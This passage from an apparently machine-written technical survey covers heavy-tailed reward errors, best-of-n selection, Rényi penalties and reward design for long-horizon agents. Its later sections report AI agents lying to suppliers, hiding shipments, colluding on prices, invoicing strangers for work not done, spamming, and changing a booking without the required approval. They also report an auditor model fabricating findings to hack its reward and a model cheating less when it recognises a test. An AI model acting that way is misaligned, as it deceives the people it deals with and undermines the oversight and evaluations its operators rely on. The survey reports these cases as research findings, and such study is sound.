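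Later measurements mostly agree. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, took two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem and had a small Llama model complete each one 5,000 times. They scored the completions with a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. A normal curve fitted to the top 20% of scores explained 99.6% of the variation in one probability plot and 99.9% in the other, and nine further cases looked similar. The top 20% contains 1,000 scores per case, so this is good evidence about the upper tail down to perhaps one answer in a thousand.

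*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) found that three reward models' scores for a single prompt consistently resembled a mixture of two normal distributions. The paper suggests that training on preferred and rejected answers separates the scores into two clusters. Such a mixture is light-tailed, even if its histogram has a long shoulder.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that when reward models score each token in their vocabulary on its own, the scores have a long right tail, with most tokens scoring low and a few scoring much higher. This skew does not establish a heavy tail in the mathematical sense, and scores for full answers may be distributed differently.

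### False signs of a heavy tail

Tail estimates can be badly wrong in either direction. Zhou (2026) showed this in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, using toxicity scores for text from four language models. Zhou estimated the shape parameter ξ, which is positive for a power-law tail and zero for an exponential tail.

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. The pilot estimates used only the top 5% of scores, or 100 values per condition. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. A standard goodness-of-fit test on the pilot data had not detected a problem.

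Bounded scores also gave a false sign of a heavy tail. The toxicity classifier produces probabilities between 0 and 1, and analysing them directly gave ξ between 0.9 and 1.2, which would indicate an extremely heavy tail. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, ξ lay between −0.18 and 0 at the highest threshold. The choice of threshold also mattered, since two models appeared to have different tails at only one of five thresholds.

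Zhou notes that the problem with bounded scores does not affect the results of Kwa and colleagues, because the reward models they tested produce unbounded scores. But Kwa and colleagues did not check whether a fitted tail model gives stable estimates at different thresholds. The top 5% of their 16,000 Llama sequences contains 800 scores, which is enough to estimate a ξ near zero with a standard error of about 0.035, by the formula Zhou uses.

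The lognormal distribution has ξ = 0 but is heavy-tailed, and the catastrophic Goodhart theorem applies to it, so even a perfect estimate of ξ = 0 would not prove that the tail is light. Comparing the tail with an exponential distribution is therefore more informative here than using the Hill estimator, which is designed for power laws.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection uses a reward model without training the policy. The starting policy generates n answers, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This makes any answer at most n times as likely as before, so raising the chance of an error from one in 10¹² to one in 100,000, as in the power-law example, would take at least ten million samples.

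Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, analysed best-of-n for rewards with sub-Weibull tails, which satisfy

P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ)

for some positive K. The tail is like a normal distribution's at θ = 2 and like an exponential's at θ = 1. Values of θ below 1 allow heavy tails, but never ones as heavy as a power law. They prove that the mean score of the best of n answers grows at most in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ).

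Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 at most roughly doubles this rate when θ = 1, but quadruples it when θ = 0.5. The largest of 10,000 errors averages about 10 for an exponential distribution with mean 1, about 97 for a Weibull distribution with θ = 0.5 and mean 2, and about 177 for the power law above, which also has mean 2. The growth is slow enough that best-of-n cannot produce unlimited proxy reward at a fixed n.

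However, limited proxy reward does not guarantee higher utility. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n selection with independent utility and error, using up to 65,536 samples and 100 trials per setting. Utility had twice the standard deviation of the error wherever the error's variance was finite. With normal errors, utility rose steadily with n. With lognormal and Student's t errors, it rose and then fell, peaking between 100 and 1,000 samples in five of six cases. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose mean is infinite, selection barely raised utility.

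Best-of-n can also fail when every distribution is normal. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let correct answers have mean score μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and let wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the wrong ones catch up at roughly

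n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, this is about 260 samples. Raising the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.5 reduces it to about 7. The formula is an approximation for large n, so the figure of 7 mainly shows how sensitive the result is to the spread.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had a larger variance. In some settings, the selected answers became less accurate as the number of samples grew, even though larger samples were more likely to include a correct answer. This is direct evidence that selecting answers by reward-model score can go wrong even when the scores don't have a heavy tail.

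They also propose a rule for when to stop sampling. It fits two normal distributions to the scores, assumes that the one with the higher mean represents correct answers, and applies the formula. With the reward model most prone to the problem, the rule improved accuracy and saved computation on the datasets where extra samples did harm, but it did not improve accuracy on the others. The rule's assumption fails if wrong answers score higher on average.

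A heavy tail can help if correct answers produce it. For example, if correct scores follow a power law with index 2 and wrong scores follow one with index 3, the highest correct score among n samples grows as n^(1/2) and the highest wrong score as n^(1/3), so more samples improve accuracy. The tail of the overall scores isn't enough to tell this case from the one where the indices are swapped.

The search method of Li and colleagues predicts the best achievable score from a small sample and uses the remaining computation where the prediction is highest. On one set of competition problems, it raised the total score for the small Llama model from 92.9 to 120.2 with 1,000 samples per problem, but the same reward model both guided the search and produced the scores. The method also calls for caution because it favours partial answers whose scores vary widely, and Yano and colleagues show that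 wide variation among wrong answers is a danger.

### Rényi and chi-squared penalties

The KL penalty fails because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio π/π₀, which grows very slowly as the ratio does. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, raises the ratio to a power first:

D_α(π‖π₀) = (1/(α−1))·log E[(π/π₀)^α],

where the expectation is over answers from the starting policy. As α approaches 1, it becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average squared distance of the ratio from 1.

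The next table shows what it takes to make an error above one million as likely as 1 in 100,000, for three heavy-tailed error distributions.

| Error tail | Original chance | KL | Rényi, α = 2 | Rényi, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, θ = 0.5 | e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.01 | 977 | 983 |
| Power law, index 2 | 10⁻¹² | 0.00015 | 4.6 | 10.4 |
| Power law, index 1.5 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.00008 | 0.1 | 3.5 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that for sub-Weibull rewards, a limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the gain in mean proxy reward. The gain is at most

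C·(2^(1/θ)·[D_α(π‖π₀) + c]^(1/θ) + 2),

where C is the scale of the reward and c depends on α and θ. This rules out unlimited proxy reward at a fixed divergence, which KL cannot do for θ below 1.

The theorem is useful mainly for showing that the gain is finite, because its numerical bound is loose. With θ = 0.5 and α = 2, the bound is more than 300 times C even if the policy has not changed. The theorem also bounds only the proxy reward and does not guarantee any improvement in utility.

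The theorem does not cover power laws, but Hölder's inequality gives a similar guarantee if the reward's moment of order α/(α−1) is finite. This is the 1+ε moment condition from bandit theory, with ε = 1/(α−1). At α = 2, it requires finite variance. For the power law with index 1.5, α must exceed 3. At α = 2, a policy can still gain without limit under that power law, because the penalty for the trick in the last row of the table keeps falling as the errors become rarer and larger.

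The optimal policies also differ. KL multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With a Rényi limit, the factor is proportional to

(r − t)^(1/(α−1)) for rewards r above a threshold t, and zero below it.

At α = 2, an answer 1,000 points above the threshold gets a factor 1,000 times as large as an answer 1 point above it. Under KL with β = 1, the ratio would be e⁹⁹⁹. The Rényi solution loses some variety, though, because it never produces answers that score below the threshold.

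*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses the chi-squared divergence in a method that trains a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. An error guarantee that holds on the training data carries over to any new policy at the price of a factor that grows with the chi-squared divergence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for example, the average size of the error under a new policy is at most

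√((1 + χ²)·E[X²]),

with the mean squared error E[X²] taken under the starting policy. If E[X²] is 0.01 and χ² is 8, the average error is at most 0.3. The paper uses arguments of this kind to prove that its method resists overoptimization. Its proof assumes that the class of rewards it can represent includes the true one, up to a constant for each prompt. The inequality is also uninformative if the squared error has an infinite mean.

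### A stress test with artificial tails

Zhang and colleagues compared the penalties by training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps. A small reward model supplied the proxy reward. A stronger reward model, not used in training, scored the language model's answers to 128 held-out prompts every ten steps.

The researchers added heavy tails deliberately because open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. After rescaling the proxy reward r, they replaced it with sign(r)·|r|^κ, where κ was 1, 6, 8 or 10. This keeps the order of the answers but greatly exaggerates the extremes. At κ = 10, a reward of 3 becomes 59,049 and a reward of 0.5 becomes about 0.001. If the original reward has a tail like a normal distribution's, the new one is sub-Weibull with θ = 2/κ, or 0.2 at κ = 10.

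Under the KL penalty with κ above 1, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the independent score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the independent score usually rose and then levelled off. Adding heavy-tailed random noise to the reward, instead of raising it to a power, produced the same pattern. A similar contrast appeared in a test where the extreme rewards came from adversarial exploitation of a reward model.

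The results support Rényi penalties as a defence, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tail. Every run used β = 1, and for any given policy the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence, so the Rényi penalty was stronger as well as differently shaped. A KL penalty with a larger β might also have prevented some of the collapse.

The experiment also differs from the theorem because GRPO's normalization limits every advantage. Suppose the four answers to a prompt get rewards of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. GRPO standardizes these to advantages of −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. At κ = 10 the advantages become −0.6, −0.6, −0.5 and 1.7, so training reinforces the top answer and discourages the other three almost equally. The collapse under KL may come partly from this loss of information about good answers that don't score highest, which would be a different problem from the theorem's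 unbounded rewards.

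## Simulations and reports of long-horizon agents

Most of the rewards discussed so far are for a single answer, a bet or a short game. An agent that runs a shop for a year takes thousands of actions, and each can affect what it earns later. Its return can therefore be extreme even if no single reward is.

### How longer runs spread returns

If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1−γ)², as Fu and colleagues proved. This bound is 10,000 at γ = 0.99 and a million at γ = 0.999, so a horizon ten times as long raises it a hundredfold.

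The variance reaches its limit only if a single coin toss decides every reward, giving 1 at each step after heads and −1 at each step after tails. If the coin is tossed again at each step, the rewards mostly cancel and the variance is 1/(1−γ²). Most long tasks fall between these two cases.

| How rewards of 1 and −1 arise | Variance at γ = 0.99 | Variance at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| A new toss at every step | 50 | 500 |
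| Good and bad spells of 200 steps on average | 5,000 | 90,500 |
| One toss for the whole run | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The variance depends heavily on how long the consequences of an event last. A shop that sets a bad price for one day loses little, but one that signs a bad contract in the first week may lose money on it all year.

Each of these returns has a fixed maximum and minimum, so none is heavy-tailed. The longer horizon mainly creates a problem of scale for the critic. A low γ would avoid this problem but would also hide delayed consequences, as may have happened in Time Pilot. In a 3,000-step task, discounting reduces a reward at the end to 5% of its size at γ = 0.999 and to less than one ten-trillionth at γ = 0.99.

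### Gains that multiply

Returns spread much faster when gains and losses are proportional to what the agent already has. Consider a fair coin toss that adds 50% to the agent's money on heads and removes 40% on tails. Each round multiplies the expected amount by 1.05, so the mean after 100 rounds is about 131 times the starting amount. The median run has 50 heads and 50 tails and ends with (1.5 × 0.6)⁵⁰ of the starting amount, or about 0.5%. Only 14% of runs end with a gain, and about 1% end above the mean.

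Although each round has only two outcomes, the final amount is effectively heavy-tailed. Its logarithm is a sum of independent terms, so it is roughly normal, and the amount itself is roughly lognormal. If the rounds continue forever, the expected return at γ = 0.99 is infinite, as it was for the investor whose wealth grew by 5% a step, even though almost every run leads to ruin.

The agent can do better by betting only a fraction F of its money in each round. The logarithm of its money then grows on average by

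½·log(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²)

per round, which is highest at F = 0.25. Investors know this rule as the Kelly criterion. The table gives results as multiples of the starting money.

| Fraction bet | Mean, 100 rounds | Median, 100 rounds | Mean, 1,000 rounds | Median, 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 131 | 0.005 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ |
| Half | 12 | 1 | 5.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| A quarter | 3.5 | 1.9 | 250,000 | 498 |

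An agent maximizing CVaR, the average of the worst runs, would reject even the quarter bet, because after 1,000 rounds the worst 5% of runs still average about 0.6 times the starting money.

### Agents trained on the ruinous bet

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) trained PPO on this game in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*. The game is non-ergodic, meaning that the average across many runs differs from the average over time within a single long run. The agent started with 100 and chose what fraction to bet in each round. After 100,000 training episodes with standard settings, they ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds. The median run ended with 0.00025.

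The mean of those 100 runs was 115. When Baumann and colleagues ran the same policy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,000 because the larger sample included more of the rare, very successful runs. Some runs like these had also occurred during training and taught the agent to value risky bets highly. Betting everything maximizes the expected return, which was the objective the agent was given.

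They then trained PPO on the change in the logarithm of the agent's money. The median rose to 5,645 and the mean of 100 runs to 15,883. Always betting a quarter of its money would have given a median of about 50,000, so the agent had not found the best policy. In some training runs it settled on betting nothing.

The logarithm suits this game because the game's rules are known. For other tasks, Baumann and colleagues learn a transformation from data:

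1. Record how the running return R changes over a run.
2. Estimate v(u), the average squared size of the next change when R = u, by fitting a smooth curve.
3. Compute h(x), the integral of 1/√v(u) up to x.
4. Train the agent on the changes in h(R).

In the betting game, the changes are proportional to R, so v(u) is proportional to u². The integral of 1/u is the logarithm, so the method recovers the right transformation. Agents trained with the learned transformation had a median of about 17,500.

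The exponential transformation used in the entropic objective did worse. Its risk-averse form always led to betting nothing, and its risk-seeking form soon produced numbers too large for the computer to represent.

Two robot-control tests give weaker support. Baumann and colleagues trained policies with and without the learned transformation, then lengthened a pole or an arm link before testing them. The transformation helped slightly with the pole. With the arm, only the policy trained with the transformation coped. Each test had just five runs. Rewards in these tasks do not compound, so better-scaled rewards may explain the gains equally as well as long-run growth does. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that the method is also limited by needing a recorded trajectory of returns before it can learn the transformation.

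Expected return remains a sensible goal for an owner who can pool many independent bets. If 100 agents shared their money equally after each round of the full bet, their money would typically grow by about 4.9% per round, whereas a single agent typically loses about 5% per round. The experiment shows that an agent can learn the ruinous bet through ordinary training in a small game. Extending this result to a large trading agent is an inference.

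### A simulated year of vending

Language-model agents now run simulated businesses whose score has no fixed maximum. *Vending-Bench* (2025) introduced a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine. Each subtask is simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs.

*Vending-Bench 2* is the current version of the vending machine simulation from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to find suppliers, negotiate by email, stock the machine and set prices. Suppliers may try to cheat it or go out of business. A run ends early if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and according to the prompt, only the final bank balance counts.

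In mid-November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on the benchmark, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with $16,484 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with $15,515. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. It recognized the benchmark and suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were tests. It placed small orders, missed wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributed only part of its low score to this caution.

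Each average on a September leaderboard covered five runs and had a ± figure, such as $1,074 for GPT-6 Astra and $2,094 for Claude Opus 5. The spread between runs for Opus 5 was 19% of its average if these figures are standard deviations, or 42% if they are standard errors of the mean. Both are far smaller than in the betting game, where the standard deviation after 100 rounds of the full bet is about 4,600 times the mean.

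This is probably because one machine can serve only a limited number of customers. Once it is well stocked, profits mostly add up rather than compound, even though the score has no formal upper limit.

However, five runs provide little information about rare disasters. If a model went bankrupt in 5% of its runs, a set of five would include no bankruptcies 77% of the time. Doing enough runs to measure the tail is expensive. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of a single GPT-6 Astra run at $810.

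The choice of average also matters. Andon Labs offers both arithmetic and geometric means. Like Baumann and colleagues' objective, the geometric mean is based on logarithms. If four runs end with $10,000 and one with $100, the arithmetic mean is $8,020, but the geometric mean is about $3,980.

Other simulations cover supermarkets and online shops. *AutoVend* (2026) argues that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and it measures their work at individual vending sites and at different scales of operation.

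### Conduct under a profit goal

In September, Andon Labs tested three newer models in six solo runs each and in four games where they competed at the same location. All three deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and it refused most customer refunds.

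Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed it had made the number up. This excludes ordinary memory errors, which are common in runs of this length.

Models with the same goal differed in whether they colluded. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in an earlier game, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

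More profitable models were not always more dishonest in Andon Labs' tests. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance of any model at the time and never lied. GPT-6 Sol lied and earned slightly less, at $14,428.

The models pursued a goal stated in the prompt and were not trained on the vending balance, so these results do not show what training on an unbounded reward would do. The tests also lack a comparison prompt that sets a fixed profit target, such as $5,000, and gives no value to further profit. Without that comparison, the misconduct could come as easily from the competitive setting or the models' general habits as from the open-ended goal.

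Models that recognize a test may also behave differently in it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when one added line described the task as part of a benchmark. The same line lowered its predecessor's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative. If the pattern holds, good conduct in a recognizable simulation is weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere.

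### Businesses with real money

For Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. The agents earned nothing in 72 hours. After email providers blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. The researchers voided all the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses from job seekers' posts and sent them spam. Most of the agents were asleep most of the time, one of them for over 40 hours straight.

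A later test had stricter rules. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. They could not contact strangers to sell and had to offer easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the individual results, which give these averages:

| Model | Sales, five businesses together | Average loss per business |
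|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The model that sold nothing came first because it spent the least. This resembles the choice between the jackpot lever and the dull one. If one business idea in 100 eventually made a fortune, there would be an 86% chance that a group of 15 businesses included no such success, and even if it included one, 77 hours might be too short for the success to show. A short test therefore favours an agent that hardly tries, even if trying would earn more in the long run.

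### Goals with a target

Some goals have a best level, beyond which more is worse. For example, an agent might have to keep two stocks, x and y, at 10 units each, with a score of

−(x − 10)² − (y − 10)².

The highest possible score is 0, reached when both stocks are on target. Raising x to 30 lowers the score to −400, so an agent that keeps adding to x is failing at its stated objective.

Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) report that language models told to keep several quantities in balance can drift into maximizing just one. The instructions penalize excess, so an unbounded score cannot explain the drift. The result suggests that setting an upper limit in the prompt is not always enough to stop an agent from maximizing, but it does not show that reinforcement learning caused the drift.

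*Beyond the greenwash* (2026) argues that a model that protects living systems by default may make irreversibly destructive environmental decisions when instructed to optimize only one metric.

### How developers reward long tasks

Long tasks are often rewarded only once, at the end, based on the outcome. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting, the variance of the return is at most 0.25 however many steps the task takes.

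*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, Microsoft, 2026) describes a system in which an agent works in an isolated environment with a simulated customer, and a program then checks the records the agent leaves behind. In one task, a traveller asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking, and the change requires a manager's approval. The open model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, it left the booking untouched in all 20 attempts.

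Of 507 tasks, the number that the model passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. This measure is more sensitive to occasional failures than an average success rate, since an agent that succeeds 95% of the time on a task has only a 36% chance of passing it 20 times in a row. The result shows that a bounded reward given at the end can train more reliable behaviour, at least in office tasks whose results a program can check.

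The drawback is that the training signal for every action in the run depends on one number. If a model completes a task 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success, and GRPO learns nothing from them. Partial credit gives it something to learn from. But if the agent can earn partial credit repeatedly, the return again grows with the length of the run, and the agent may keep collecting points instead of finishing. Capping the total credit prevents this unlimited growth and limits the incentive to keep collecting points. The fixed milestones for kernel speed-ups do both, because each kernel gets one of four rewards.

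*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports two cases from Anthropic in which training led to reward hacking even though the reward was bounded. Rosu and Wang trained an auditor model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours over many turns of conversation. One reward was a score for how concerning the findings were, and the other was a pass-or-fail reward on models with a planted behaviour. The auditor manufactured alarming findings or described conclusions it had not established.

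Rosu and Wang then made the reward harder to exploit by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. They also had to include models with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. In the best configuration, these models made up half of each batch. The auditor reached an audit quality of 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms at the end of training.

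Like the copied GPU kernels, the pass-or-fail case shows that limiting a reward's size does not by itself prevent reward hacking.

### Reward size and the spread of traits

Training can also make a trait more common just because the trait is correlated with high rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average level of a trait. In one simulation, the reward depended on an answer's hidden quality, and the trait was only correlated with that quality. The equation closely tracked the trait's level over repeated GRPO updates. The trait could not spread if no answer showed it, however strong the correlation.

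A simple version of the equation shows where reward size matters. Suppose a training step multiplies each answer's probability by 1 + ηA, where A is the answer's advantage and η is a small step size. The average level of a trait z then changes by

η·Cov(A, z).

If A is the raw reward minus its mean, multiplying every reward by 1,000 multiplies the change by 1,000. If A is standardized, as in GRPO, the change is the product of η, the correlation between reward and trait, and the trait's standard deviation, so reward scale has no effect. For a trait found in 10% of answers, with a correlation of 0.3 and η = 0.1, one step raises its frequency from 10% to 10.9%.

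A single outlier still matters under standardization. In the earlier group of eight answers with one reward of 1,000, training would reinforce any trait that only the outlier had, such as an odd turn of phrase, and would barely distinguish among the other seven. This follows from the equation, but the simulation did not include such rewards.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, especially a misaligned one. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups. The framework addresses why traits spread in general, so it bears only indirectly on heavy-tailed rewards.

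Reward seeking, in which a model learns to pursue whatever produces its reward instead of the intended task, is a particular concern. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test that uses synthetic documents to teach a model that its grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as the user, prefers something else. They then measure whose preferences the model follows at different stages of reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3, before and after training with automatically checked rewards, and did not reproduce the original effect.
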